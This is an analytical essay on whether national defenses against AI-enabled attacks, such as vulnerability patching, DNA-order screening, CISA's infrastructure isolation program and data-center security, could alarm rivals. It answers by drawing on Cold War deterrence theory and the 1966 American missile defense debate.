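# Would Defending Society Against AI Attack Reassure Rivals or Alarm Them? Lessons from Missile Defense and Civil Defense

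## What are societal defenses against AI, and why compare them with nuclear defenses?

Societal defenses against AI are measures that reduce the harm a country would suffer from attacks carried out or assisted by AI, whoever launches them. They include patches for software flaws, checks on who orders synthetic DNA, plans for pumping water when the internet is down, and locks on the data centers where companies train AI models. Several large programs of this kind began in the United States in 2026.

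Societal defenses against AI, such as software patches, seem unthreatening because they kill nobody. The same is true of fallout shelters, yet for much of the Cold War serious people argued that protection against nuclear attack was dangerous, because it could alarm the other side into building more weapons or even striking first. On 25 June 1967, at a summit luncheon in Glassboro, New Jersey, the American defense secretary, Robert McNamara, explained to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, why missile defenses were destabilizing. Kosygin was bemused, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified government records. The talk was part of a long dispute over anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), interceptors meant to destroy incoming warheads. Civil defense, which protects the population through shelters, evacuation, stockpiles and training, drew similar suspicions.

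If that reasoning was right and also applies to AI, a country that protects itself against AI-enabled attack might provoke the attack it fears. Otherwise, hesitating over such protection would leave people needlessly exposed.

### The vocabulary of deterrence

Nuclear strategy starts from the possibility of a surprise attack. A first strike is an attack meant to destroy or sharply reduce the victim's ability to retaliate. A second strike is retaliation by the forces that survived. Suppose two countries own 100 missiles each, and a surprise attack by either would destroy 90 of the other's. If the surviving 10 could still wreck the attacker's largest cities, the victim has assured destruction, the ability to inflict unacceptable damage on an attacker even after absorbing its attack. How much damage counts as unacceptable depends on what the attacker's leaders would tolerate, which no formula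 can determine.

When both countries have this ability, they live in mutual vulnerability, meaning each can do unacceptable harm to the other and neither can prevent it. Those who favored preserving mutual vulnerability valued the caution it produces, since a leader who starts a war cannot expect to escape that harm.

That kind of caution can still break down quickly. Crisis stability is a condition in which neither side gains by attacking first during a confrontation. Thomas Schelling, the economist who did much to define the idea, worried that each side's fear could increase the other's, until a government with no wish for war attacked because it believed the other side was about to. In the early 1950s America's bombers stood on a few crowded airfields, where a surprise attack could have destroyed them, and American planners leaned toward striking first. Missile submarines eased that pressure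 because a president who is confident that they will survive an attack can wait to find out what is happening.

Arms-race stability is a similar concern over a period of years. It exists when neither side feels pressed to build more weapons because of what the other builds. In the example above, a country that learned its 10 surviving missiles could no longer reach their targets would have good reason to build several hundred more.

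Deterrence by punishment discourages an attack by threatening harm in return, while deterrence by denial discourages it by making it unlikely to achieve its aim. Societal defenses work mostly by denial, and so does resilience, the ability to absorb an attack, keep essential functions running and recover. Denial is attractive when nobody can tell who attacked, since punishment requires a known attacker. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard study of AI and biological threats, instead treats deterrence by resilience as a separate framework. It groups denial with punishment among the traditional approaches that are being challenged as AI, cheaper DNA synthesis and laboratory automation give new actors abilities that once belonged to state programs.

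Between two nuclear powers, though, denial has an awkward side. Whatever one country does to blunt an attack also blunts the other country's punishment.

### Four kinds of defense

Writers on AI safety tend to sort protective measures by when they act. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) distinguish measures that resist a shock, those that absorb it, those that help a society recover from it, and those that adapt the society so that the next shock does less harm. They also warn that there is little concrete evidence of how well most of these measures work in an AI context. The essay *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* has a similar scheme. A country can deal with AI-written scam emails, for instance, by enforcing its fraud laws, improving its spam filters and compensating victims.

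Those schemes suit a planner looking for places to stop a harm. A rival's general staff would care more about what a measure protects. Grouped that way, the measures fall into four kinds.

The first defense is securing software and infrastructure, and Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) is an example. In April 2026 the company, which makes the Claude models, gave Apple, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and other organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased model that could beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. One flaw it found had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years and would have let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. By 22 May Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. Checking, disclosing and patching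 the flaws now took longer than finding them. The model also wrote exploits, or working methods of attack, for many of the flaws it found, so it would be useful to attackers as well as defenders.

Biological and public-health defenses are the second kind. They include vaccine stockpiles, early detection of outbreaks, and control over the materials for making a pathogen. AI may help a person design a dangerous organism, but that person still has to obtain the DNA. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a new policy on screening DNA orders. NTI, a nonprofit group that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes the policy in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who takes federal money for life-science research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers and screen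 every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code. Benchtop machines that print DNA inside a laboratory may run only jobs that a verified screener has authorized, apart from limited offline use under set conditions. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. NTI points out that it does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals.

Societal defenses also include plans for keeping essential services running when some of their systems fail. CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack* opens with an imagined day in 2030 when the power fails, banks cannot pay out money, hospitals run down their backup supplies and the government does not know who is responsible. In early May 2026, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US civilian cyber defense agency, launched a program called CI Fortify to prepare for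 this kind of disruption. The American Hospital Association (2026) describes the program's two parts. In "isolation", operators cut their links to business networks and outside companies before an attack can spread to the systems that run machinery. In "recovery", they back up files, rehearse replacing equipment and prepare to work by hand.

CyberScoop's *CISA wants critical infrastructure to operate ‘weeks to months’ in isolation* describes plans for operators to agree in advance on service levels with their critical customers, including American military installations. The Record's *New CISA initiative aims for critical infrastructure to operate offline during cyberattacks* reports that CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, called AI a primary concern behind the program. Plumb (2026) reported in *CISA unveils a six-step blueprint for isolating critical infrastructure during cyberattacks*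 that by late July, CISA and security agencies in Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand had published a joint guide to isolating vital systems while keeping the services they support running.

The fourth kind is protection of the AI industry's data centers, chips and model weights (the numbers that hold what a model has learned). *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 30 November 2026) argues that Washington must treat the security of the leading AI companies as a national security responsibility and stop leaving it to private business decisions. Bengio and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI data centers may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers, though they knew of no confirmed public case of stolen weights as of December 2025. A year later, Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State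 Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, relayed a *Financial Times* story that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 on a five-level security scale. Level 3 is enough to keep out criminal gangs but not skilled hackers working for a government. The story relies on unnamed sources, so the exact rating deserves some caution.

Securing a model's weights protects the public, because a thief could use a stolen model against anyone. It also protects a source of national power, which a vaccine stockpile does only indirectly. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centers may increasingly become targets for adversaries who want to harm a rival. Their vulnerability would be useful under one proposed form of deterrence, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance.

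### The rivals and the prize

The most important rivalry here is between the United States and China. Both have nuclear weapons and leading AI companies, and they have little trust in each other. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reported in September that three American agencies had accused Chinese companies of "distilling" American models, which means training other models on their outputs. American officials also say that Chinese hackers known as Volt Typhoon have infiltrated American infrastructure so that they could damage it if a war broke out.

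Much of the case for societal defenses is unrelated to China. The CSIS essay predicts that terrorists and lone individuals may become able to launch large cyberattacks, and a hospital needs its power restored regardless of who cut it. Andersen denied that CI Fortify was a response to any particular country. Chinese planners will still want to know what these measures would mean in a war with the United States.

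The stakes are higher because AI might give one state a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all others and keep doing so. Some writers think the first country to build AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental work could gain such a lead. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, find it "not at all clear" that this is possible. The leading state would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a level it would accept, which would require many demanding technical conditions to hold at once.

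Doubts about whether such an advantage is feasible may not calm a rival. Patell and Guest argue that a government that merely believed one was coming might be tempted to launch a preventive attack, striking now because it expects to be weaker later. The analysts they draw on disagree widely about how likely this is. Defenses are meant to reduce the harm an enemy can do, and a state would need to limit the harm from retaliation as part of gaining a decisive strategic advantage.

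### Two charges against defenses

One charge is that defenses remove a rival's means of retaliation. If the country with 10 surviving missiles faces an enemy that can shoot down nine of them, its threat shrinks from guaranteed ruin to a single warhead, and the enemy has less reason to hold back. The equivalent worry for AI is that a government that counts on being able to black out an opponent's cities or sabotage its data centers may find that it no longer can. Because this charge is about capability, it would hold even if the defender had no hostile plans, since the rival has lost its protection either way.

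The other charge is that defenses reveal an intention to attack. A government that planned to start a war would expect retaliation and want its people and industry ready beforehand, so a foreign observer who saw such preparations might infer a plan to attack. CI Fortify aims to keep services going for weeks or months of conflict, with military bases among the priority customers. Anthropic, in announcing Project Glasswing, said that the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology". An American reader will probably see the first as ordinary prudence and the second as a company's view of the world. A suspicious Chinese reader could see both as signs of a plan to attack, and may not be much reassured that Anthropic is a private company. Patell and Guest cite research on Chinese military writers who treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory,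 as an extension of American state power.

One charge can apply without the other. A cellar stocked with canned food would save some lives in a nuclear war but do little to weaken a Soviet strike, so the charge about retaliation barely applies. A Soviet officer could still have wondered why Americans were suddenly stocking their cellars.

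## Why would protecting your own people threaten a rival?

A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbors, but the steps a state takes for its own safety can make other states less safe. Jervis explained this problem, known as the security dilemma, in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). Britain, for example, wanted a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy of that size could also cut off Germany's trade and colonies, whatever the British government intended.

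Even fortifications can threaten a rival. In the naval agreements of 1922, Japan accepted a fleet three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands. Japan was concerned about what forts would let the US Navy do. If the Philippines had been impregnable, American ships could have used them as a safe base for attacks on Japanese shipping. The Americans refused to discuss limits on Hawaii's defenses, arguing that these did not threaten Japan.

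City defenses against nuclear attack can threaten a rival in three ways. They can weaken its retaliation, and they can suggest hostile plans. Unless they are nearly perfect, they also work best against a force that a first strike has already reduced, which gives an advantage to the country that attacks first. An engineer with good data could estimate how a defense would affect retaliation, but what observers infer about a country's plans depends on who they are and what they already suspect.

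### Retaliation has to get through

In the late 1950s most commentators thought a few hydrogen bombs were enough to deter anybody. The journalist Richard Rovere wrote that even an enemy with ten thousand missiles would be foolish to attack a country that had ten bombs and ten obsolete bombers. Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force, replied in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958) that Rovere had assumed the ten bombs would reach their targets. Wohlstetter calculated that even if the bombers stood at ten separate sites in extremely strong shelters, each would have about a one in a million chance of surviving the attack aimed at it.

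He set six hurdles for a second-strike force, and survival was only one of them. The force also had to operate for years at a bearable cost and without accidents. Its commanders had to be able to decide to retaliate and pass on the order. The bombers or missiles then had to reach enemy territory, get past fighters and anti-aircraft missiles, and destroy targets that the enemy might have sheltered or evacuated. A Soviet bomb shelter therefore weakened American deterrence, as did a Soviet missile aimed at an American airfield.

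Shelters could greatly increase the number of weapons an attacker needed. Wohlstetter estimated that five half-megaton weapons, landing two miles off target on average, would kill half the population of an unsheltered city of 900,000. If the inhabitants had shelters able to withstand a pressure of 100 pounds per square inch, the attacker would need about 60 weapons to do the same, and with deep rock shelters it might need more than a thousand. He thought "a quite modest civil defense" could keep the damage from ten bombs tolerable. Soviet leaders might also tolerate more damage than Americans expected, since the Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and recovered.

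A modest defense can matter this much because it is far more useful to a country that strikes first, which then has few enemy missiles left to stop. In the earlier example of two countries with 100 missiles each, nine interceptors that each destroy one missile would stop all but one of the 10 enemy missiles left after their owner's surprise attack. If their owner waited and the enemy attacked with everything, 91 missiles would get through and the interceptors would have made almost no difference.

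### When would a state strike first?

Daniel Ellsberg, an economist at RAND, turned part of Wohlstetter's argument into algebra. Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, compared what a government could expect from striking with what it could expect from waiting. If peace counts as zero, his comparison reduces to a simple rule. A state strikes first if

**q × Ds + G > Df**

Here q is the state's estimate of the chance that the other side will strike if the state waits. Ds is the harm the state suffers if the other side strikes first. Df is the harm it suffers if it strikes first, mainly from retaliation, and G is what it expects to gain from winning. The state's expected net loss is q × Ds if it waits and Df minus G if it attacks.

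Under this rule, the state attacks once q rises above (Df − G) / Ds, which Ellsberg called the "critical risk". A high critical risk is safer because a government would have to be nearly certain of an attack before launching its own. The table shows how different defenses would change the critical risk of the country that builds them. The figures are invented for illustration, on a scale where an undefended country suffers damage of 100 if its enemy strikes first.

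| The builder's defense | Ds | Df | G | Critical risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 80 | 5 | 75% |
| Halves the harm in both cases | 50 | 40 | 5 | 70% |
| Leaky, and works mainly against a weakened force | 95 | 30 | 5 | 26% |
| Nearly perfect | 10 | 4 | 5 | Below zero |

Lowering the harm from retaliation does not by itself make attacking much more tempting. A defense that halves the harm from both a full attack and retaliation barely changes the temptation, and would not change it at all if there were nothing to gain from winning. The leaky defense is far more dangerous because it removes most of the harm from retaliation but hardly helps against a full attack. Its owner might now attack if it saw a 26% chance that its rival was about to. A country with a nearly perfect defense gains more from attacking than it loses, so it might attack even if it had no fear of being attacked.

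A rival can make the same calculation and will raise its own estimate of q. Whether it then attacks depends on its own critical risk, which the builder's city defenses do not lower. If the builder keeps its missiles safe in submarines, a rival that strikes first will still suffer terrible retaliation. The rival is more likely to respond by building more missiles, which damages arms-race stability more than crisis stability. An attack becomes much more tempting if the builder has defended its cities but left its weapons exposed.

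Ellsberg's own example was a plan to put unprotected American missiles in Europe. They would have added little to American retaliation, because a surprise attack could destroy them, but they would have made an American first strike more effective. Soviet leaders would have had more reason both to expect an attack and to launch one. Ellsberg named fallout shelters among the measures his method could test, but he gave no verdict on them because the answer depends on how they change all of these factors together.

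Real leaders may not calculate in this way. Davis (1989), in *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking*, began by writing short stories that led plausibly to a nuclear first strike, then compared them with research on how people make mistakes. Most of the routes to war involved desperation and fatalism, such as a belief that total war was coming anyway. Leaders in that state would care about how much worse off they would be if they went second, roughly the gap between Ds and Df. Davis thought that constantly reminding them that no first strike could save the country would steady them, because they would then lose nothing that mattered most by going second. A defense that seemed to let whoever struck first survive would undermine that reminder, even if it could not actually do so.

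### How fear of attack feeds on itself

The value of q is one government's guess about another government that is also guessing, and it is never quite zero. Schelling argued in *Threat That Leaves Something to Chance* (1980) that even an orderly government with cool-headed leaders makes decisions imperfectly in a crisis. Its members have different values and information, they act on ambiguous evidence, and the outcome may depend on who is in the room.

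Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether small fears of this kind could grow into large ones. He imagined going downstairs at night with a gun and meeting a burglar who also had one. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly, but either might shoot because he thinks the other is about to shoot in self-defense.

Schelling's mathematical model was less alarming than the story. He gave two rational players a known chance of attacking by mistake or out of madness. In his main example, if peace was worth 1, a successful surprise attack was worth 0.5 and suffering one was worth −0.5. Both players held back if each one's chance of attacking irrationally was below 50%, but both attacked if either's chance was above 50%. There was no gradual spiral, because each player either had enough reason to attack from the start or could see that neither did. A leaky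 defense would make this situation worse by making a surprise attack more rewarding, which lowers the 50% limit.

Schelling did find a spiral when he added warning systems to his analysis. A radar operator who tries harder not to miss an attacking plane will more often mistake a seagull for one. A government that fears a surprise attack will accept more of these false alarms, which makes it more likely to attack by mistake. Its rival then has more to fear and accepts more false alarms too. A defense that frightened a rival could start this process even if neither government wanted a war.

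Schelling's remedy was to protect weapons rather than people. A system with a 50-50 chance of saving Chicago was discouraging, but one that saved a large fraction of the bombers and missiles could guarantee retaliation. By the same logic, a weapon that could kill only civilians was "profoundly defensive", since its owner gained nothing by using it first. Schelling compared this to the old practice of exchanging hostages, with each side now holding the other's whole population. He added that the implications for civil defense also depended on other dangers, such as limited war or mischief by a third country.

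Schelling wrote that people can evacuate or go underground, but only temporarily. An enemy might wait until they had to return, and a government that expected this would be under pressure to attack while its people were still safe. It would have a few days to negotiate terms that made going back to normal acceptable.

### What building a defense reveals

According to Jervis, governments pay particular attention to acts they think a peaceful state would not take. For example, in January 1939 Mussolini told the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, that Hitler was arming for defense. Chamberlain replied that Germany was already too strong for any combination of powers to attack successfully, so it could not want more weapons for defense.

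Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, shows how strong such an inference should be. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 10% of rivals are aggressive, and that 90% of aggressive states but only 30% of peaceful ones would build a certain defense. Out of 100 rivals, 9 of the 10 aggressive ones and 27 of the 90 peaceful ones would build it. Since 9 of these 36 builders are aggressive, seeing a rival build the defense should raise the estimated chance that it is aggressive from 10% to 25%.

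Now suppose that 80% of peaceful states would build it anyway, because they fear accidents, terrorists or some other country. Then 72 peaceful states build it alongside the 9 aggressive ones, and the observer's suspicion rises only to about 11%. The defense could be identical in both cases, but the observer reaches a different conclusion because peaceful states have more reasons to build it in the second.

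Rivals can also learn from a state's decision not to build. In the first case, only one of the 64 states that do not build is aggressive, so holding back lowers suspicion to less than 2%. In the second case, it lowers suspicion only to about 5%. A government that gives up a defense most peaceful states would want therefore reassures its rivals less, and it also goes without the protection.

The observer's starting point matters even more. An observer who already sees a 50% chance that a rival is aggressive would raise that to 75% in the first case and 53% in the second. Jervis warned that states tend to underestimate how much they threaten others. A government that makes this mistake may read its rival's alarm as hostility and arm itself further, which would confirm the rival's suspicion.

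The political climate affects how many peaceful states would build a given system. Rothenberg (1967), in *Strategy, Arms Control, and the Deployment of Defensive Weapons Systems*, thought that an American policy of limiting damage by striking Soviet weapons might look more provocative if tensions eased greatly. One explanation is that a peaceful country has less need for such a policy when war seems remote.

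A leaky defense may look suspicious for a related reason. If it cannot stop a full attack but could stop the missiles left after a first strike, a rival will wonder why a country that didn't plan to strike first would pay for it. The country might want protection against accidental launches, but the rival might find that explanation more convincing if the country had not also bought missiles accurate enough to destroy weapons on the ground.

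More suspicion does not automatically lead to war. Suppose an observer thinks an aggressive state has an even chance of attacking in a crisis and a peaceful state would never attack. Raising the observer's suspicion that the state is aggressive from 10% to 25% then raises q from 5% to 12.5%. That increase would not lead a government with a critical risk of 75% to attack, but it would lead one with a critical risk of 10% to do so. How dangerous a signal is depends heavily on how much retaliation an attacker would expect.

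### Jervis's four worlds

Jervis generalized these concerns into a theory of how severe the security dilemma is under different conditions. Its severity depends on whether attacking is easier than defending, and on whether states can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. Combining these possibilities gives four worlds.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
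| **Offensive and defensive preparations look alike** | Doubly dangerous. Even peaceful states may behave like aggressors. | A security dilemma exists, but peaceful states may still find policies that suit both. |
| **Offensive and defensive preparations look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible. Peaceful states get some warning. | Doubly stable. |

Europe before the First World War came close to the doubly dangerous world, mostly because its leaders believed that attack had the advantage. They rushed to mobilize first, although trenches and machine guns in fact favored the defender. Jervis wrote that if the leaders had known this, they would have rushed for their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory.

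Nuclear weapons reverse the usual labels of offense and defense. Neither side can stop a nuclear attack, so each depends on its ability to retaliate for its safety. Jervis therefore classed missiles aimed at cities as defensive when neither side can protect its civilians. He also classed warning systems and hardened missile sites as defensive, because they do not make a first strike easier. But he considered city defenses, whether interceptors or shelters, "predominantly offensive" because a state that could protect its population from retaliation could change the status quo by force.

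A nuclear world would be doubly stable if both countries relied on missile submarines that the other could not find. Each could retaliate, and a peaceful state could show its intentions by not developing ways to hunt the other's submarines. Effective city defenses would undermine this stability even if the submarines stayed hidden, by stopping their missiles after launch.

However, Jervis also thought resilience could make a state less threatening. States that can survive a surprise attack have time to wait and see, and can risk trusting others. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain, safe on its island, took a relaxed view of disturbances on the continent, while Austria, which had strong powers on its borders, felt it had to interfere in its neighbors' affairs.

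Protection becomes threatening when a state is so secure that it would lose little from a complete breakdown in relations, because others then have few "hostages for its good behavior". Jervis thought the best situation was one in which a state would suffer little if others cheated it but a great deal in a long war. By that standard, a country can safely become harder to surprise or cripple, but its rivals will worry if it no longer has anything to fear from war, even if its preparations are called defensive.

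### The case for defense

Other strategists thought this reasoning was badly wrong. Among them were Herman Kahn, who had studied weapons and strategy at RAND for eleven years, and Donald Brennan, his colleague at the Hudson Institute, another research center. They argued that defense deters attacks, saves lives if deterrence fails and is morally better than holding populations hostage.

Defense deters partly by denial. If an attacker expects its missiles to achieve less, G falls in its calculation and its critical risk rises. A defended country can also make more believable threats on behalf of its allies. Kahn called this "Type II deterrence", the ability to deter a major provocation such as an invasion of Western Europe. Soviet leaders knew that an American president whose own cities were defenseless might not risk them for Paris or Bonn.

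The same ability alarms a rival because it supports a threat to strike first, even if the purpose is to defend Europe. Ellsberg accepted that this threat might deter some Soviet provocations, but he objected to the policy because it conflicted with deterring a Soviet attack on the United States itself. Jervis agreed with Kahn that the United States could have Type II deterrence without being able to disarm the Soviet Union. Soviet retaliation could be terrible enough to deter an American attack unless the United States faced an enormous loss, such as the loss of Europe. He thought such a delicate balance would be very hard to achieve.

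Some people who otherwise relied on deterrence also argued that defenses could save lives. Wohlstetter knew of no reliable way to avoid enormous damage from a carefully planned surprise attack. But he thought a war might start by accident, with a smaller and less organized first wave. Defenses and shelters, combined with strikes to disrupt the next wave, might then allow 120 million Americans to survive instead of 50 million. He wrote that it would be "quite wrong to dismiss this as an unimportant difference".

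The American population was then about 175 million, so protection on that scale would have cut American deaths in a war from about 125 million to 55 million. Judged only by expected American deaths, the protection would have been worth having unless it made war more than about 2.3 times as likely. Kahn and his critics could agree on that calculation and still disagree about defenses, because nobody knew how much defenses would change the chance of war.

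Brennan argued on moral grounds that a government should care more about keeping its own citizens alive than about being able to kill the enemy's. He popularized the acronym MAD, for mutual assured destruction, to mock the policy. He thought it perverse to leave a population exposed on purpose so that an enemy could feel secure. Defenders of mutual vulnerability can answer that they also want to save lives, by preventing war. That does not fully meet the objection, since some people think it is wrong to threaten millions of civilians even if the threat works. But one country's shield does not end the threat to the other country's civilians, so the moral case is stronger if both sides replace offensive weapons with defenses, as Brennan wanted.

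### How good does the defense have to be?

A defense that does not work at all saves nobody and leaves the rival able to retaliate. It can still alarm the rival, because the government building it might falsely believe that it works. Such a defense has almost no benefit to offset the suspicion it creates.

Leaky defenses produce the sharpest conflict. They work best against a small, disorganized attack, which a country might face from an accidental launch or a weaker third country. A country that had destroyed most of its enemy's missiles would face the same kind of attack in retaliation. A leaky defense that is useful for innocent purposes is therefore also useful to an aggressor, and no improvement in the design can fully separate the two uses.

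A country with a small or vulnerable arsenal has much more reason to fear a leaky defense, because it would have fewer missiles left after an attack. Schelling calculated how many missiles an attacker would need to leave its victim with fewer than 100, if each shot had a 50% chance of destroying its target. The attacker would need just over 200 against a force of 200, more than 800 against 400, and more than 2,400 against 800. If each interceptor stopped one missile, nine interceptors would let through 91 of 100 surviving missiles, but only one of 10.

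A nearly perfect defense on one side alone would save the most lives and alarm the rival most. Wohlstetter pointed out that a country with a leakproof defense could credibly threaten massive retaliation even over minor disputes, since it would be in no danger. It could force its rival into concessions without firing a shot. If both sides had such defenses, he thought, neither could deter the other, but this would hardly matter because a nuclear war would do little harm to their people.

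The political scientist Charles Glaser challenged that hopeful conclusion in 1984, arguing that even effective defenses could make a country less safe. His main point was that small changes in forces do little to upset mutual vulnerability. If 1,000 warheads would reach a country's cities, losing 100 of them changes very little. But if both sides had nearly perfect defenses, an improvement that got just 10 warheads through could matter a great deal, so each country would constantly watch for such an improvement and try to find one first. Leaders might also be more willing to consider nuclear war if they expected it to do less damage, so the chance of war could rise by more than the damage fell. Glaser's argument does not prove that this would happen, but it does mean that stopping missiles is not enough to show that a country is safer, because its defenses would have to stay nearly perfect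 for years against a rival with strong reasons to defeat them.

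## What did the American missile defense debate of the 1960s establish?

In late 1966 the American government had to decide whether to build a missile defense, and the decision depended largely on how hard the Soviet Union would work to defeat it. The US Army had developed Nike-X, a system of radars and two kinds of nuclear-armed interceptor. Spartan would destroy warheads above the atmosphere, more than 400 nautical miles from its launcher. Sprint, which could climb to 80,000 feet in ten seconds, would destroy those that got past Spartan, after the air had separated them from lightweight decoys.

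The United States was under strong pressure to build a missile defense. The Soviet Union was installing interceptors around Moscow and adding long-range missiles faster than American intelligence had forecast. China had launched a nuclear-armed missile with a range of 400 miles. Congress had approved about $168 million in production money that the Defense Department had not requested, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, wanted to go ahead. McNamara set out his objections in a *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, which includes his staff's estimates of how many Americans would die with and without a defense.

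### How many Americans would die?

McNamara compared two ways of using Nike-X to protect cities from a Soviet attack. A light system would cover the whole country with Spartans and put Sprints around the 25 largest cities, for $9.9 billion. A heavy system would protect 50 cities with more than six times as many Sprints, for $19.4 billion. He expected the final costs to be 50 to 100% higher. He thought any such program would grow to about $40 billion over ten years, partly because people in places like Tampa and Sacramento would object to paying for the defense of New York.

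The table gives projected American deaths in 1976, in millions. The last two columns give the American critical risk, calculated with Ellsberg's rule, above which striking first looks better than waiting. One column assumes that American leaders place no value on winning, and the other that they value it as much as avoiding 20 million American deaths.

| American defense | Deaths if the Soviets strike first | Deaths if the US strikes first | Critical risk, no gain from winning | Critical risk, gain of 20 |
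|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 80 | 80% | 60% |
| Light, no Soviet response | 15 | 15 | 100% | Below zero |
| Heavy, no Soviet response | 10 | 5 | 50% | Below zero |
| Light, after a Soviet build-up | 90 | 75 | 83% | 61% |
| Heavy, after a Soviet build-up | 75 | 70 | 93% | 67% |

If the Soviet Union did nothing to counter it, the light system would save 85 million Americans in a Soviet first strike. Soviet planners would have cared more about how many Americans would die if the United States struck first, because that number measures the Soviet Union's power to retaliate. It would fall from 80 million to 15 million or 5 million.

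If winning has no value, the light system makes a first strike less tempting. Under the light system, the same number of Americans die whichever side attacks first, so the United States could not save lives by striking first. With the heavy system, striking first halves American deaths, and the critical risk drops to 50%. The light Nike-X system would, at least on paper, have worked as well against a full attack as against a weakened one, unlike the leaky defenses that worried Wohlstetter.

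The light system looks much less reassuring if American leaders place some value on winning. Without defenses, leaders who did not fear a Soviet attack would strike first only if they valued victory above 80 million American lives. The light system lowers that threshold to 15 million, and the heavy system lowers it to 5 million. If leaders valued victory at 20 million lives, either system would make a first strike attractive, however small the risk of a Soviet attack, until the Soviets responded to the defenses. Soviet planners also had to consider a president who was losing a war in Europe, even if it is hard to imagine a president making this calculation in peacetime.

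The fall in deaths is stronger evidence than the contrast between 100% and 50%. McNamara warned that small changes in forces or in the pattern of attack could change the figures a lot, and the figures all appear to be rounded to the nearest 5 million. Because of rounding alone, the critical risk with the heavy system could be anywhere between 20% and 100%. The estimates also assumed that the interceptors would work well. Sprint's tests had so far produced one complete success, two partial successes and three failures, and Spartan was still being designed.

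McNamara thought it "most unrealistic" to assume that the Soviet Union would not respond. If the Soviets built 200 mobile missiles against the light system or 650 against the heavy one, American deaths would rise to the levels in the last two rows. Both countries would then have spent a great deal "without any gain in real security to either side".

His own figures are more favorable to Nike-X than that. Even after the Soviet build-up, the heavy system saves 25 million people in a Soviet first strike, and the critical risk is higher than with no defense. The most dangerous years would be those between the American deployment and the Soviet response. However, if Soviet leaders anticipated the defenses, they might build more missiles than they needed, and the system could then fail to save those 25 million lives.

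### Was offense cheaper than defense?

McNamara's argument assumed that the Soviet Union could afford to respond. His staff estimated the cost-exchange ratio, the amount one side must spend to offset each dollar the other spends. The ratio depended on how many American deaths Soviet leaders thought they needed to threaten.

| American deaths the Soviets think they need to threaten | Soviet cost of offsetting each $1 of American defense |
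|---|---|
| 22 million | $0.25 |
| 33 million | $0.50 |
| 44 million | $1.00 |
| 55 million | $1.25 |
| 66 million | $1.67 |

Offense was therefore cheaper only if Soviet leaders would settle for threatening fewer than 44 million deaths. But McNamara told Johnson that the Soviets would want to restore the threat to about 80 million, which is beyond the table's range. Even to threaten 66 million, the Soviet Union would have had to outspend a much richer country.

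The overruns that McNamara expected could close this gap. If the American system cost twice the estimate and the Soviet missiles stayed on budget, the Soviet cost per American dollar, at 66 million deaths, would fall from $1.67 to about 83 cents. But Soviet missiles could run over budget too, and the figures do not show that offense is always cheaper than defense. McNamara's stronger point was that Soviet leaders had an overwhelming reason to respond, even if they had to spend more than the United States did.

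### The Joint Chiefs' reply

Johnson heard both sides in Texas on 6 December 1966. According to the *Notes on Meeting with the President in Austin, Texas, December 6, 1966*, General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said nobody could confidently predict the Soviet reaction. He argued that a build-up would use up Soviet resources, and that putting several warheads on each missile would reduce the Soviets' total explosive power and leave them unsure which targets they would hit. Wheeler thought Nike-X might save 30 to 50 million lives and would strengthen deterrence whatever the Soviets did, because deterrence was "a state of mind" as well as a matter of technology.

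Wheeler also said that Nike-X would "demonstrate that we are not first-strike minded". He argued that a country without defenses seemed interested only in offense. But an aggressor would also want to protect its cities, so building defenses is weak evidence of peaceful plans. A few minutes earlier, Wheeler had complained that new Soviet forces could "reduce our first-strike capability", so a Soviet official who heard both remarks would hardly have found Nike-X reassuring.

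McNamara replied that it was "inconceivable" that the Soviet Union would not react. If the United States built the light system and then struck first, about 70 million Soviet citizens but only 15 million Americans would die. He predicted two decades of escalation that would cost each side $30–40 billion and leave neither better off. General Harold Johnson, the army's chief of staff, objected that the critical question was how many Americans would be killed or injured, and that a defense would reduce that number. McNamara "completely disagreed" because he expected the Soviets to restore their threat.

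Later in the meeting, General John McConnell of the air force, arguing for a new missile, said that $2.5 million spent on offense could force the Soviets to spend $80 million on defense. McNamara pointed out that he opposed Nike-X for the same reason.

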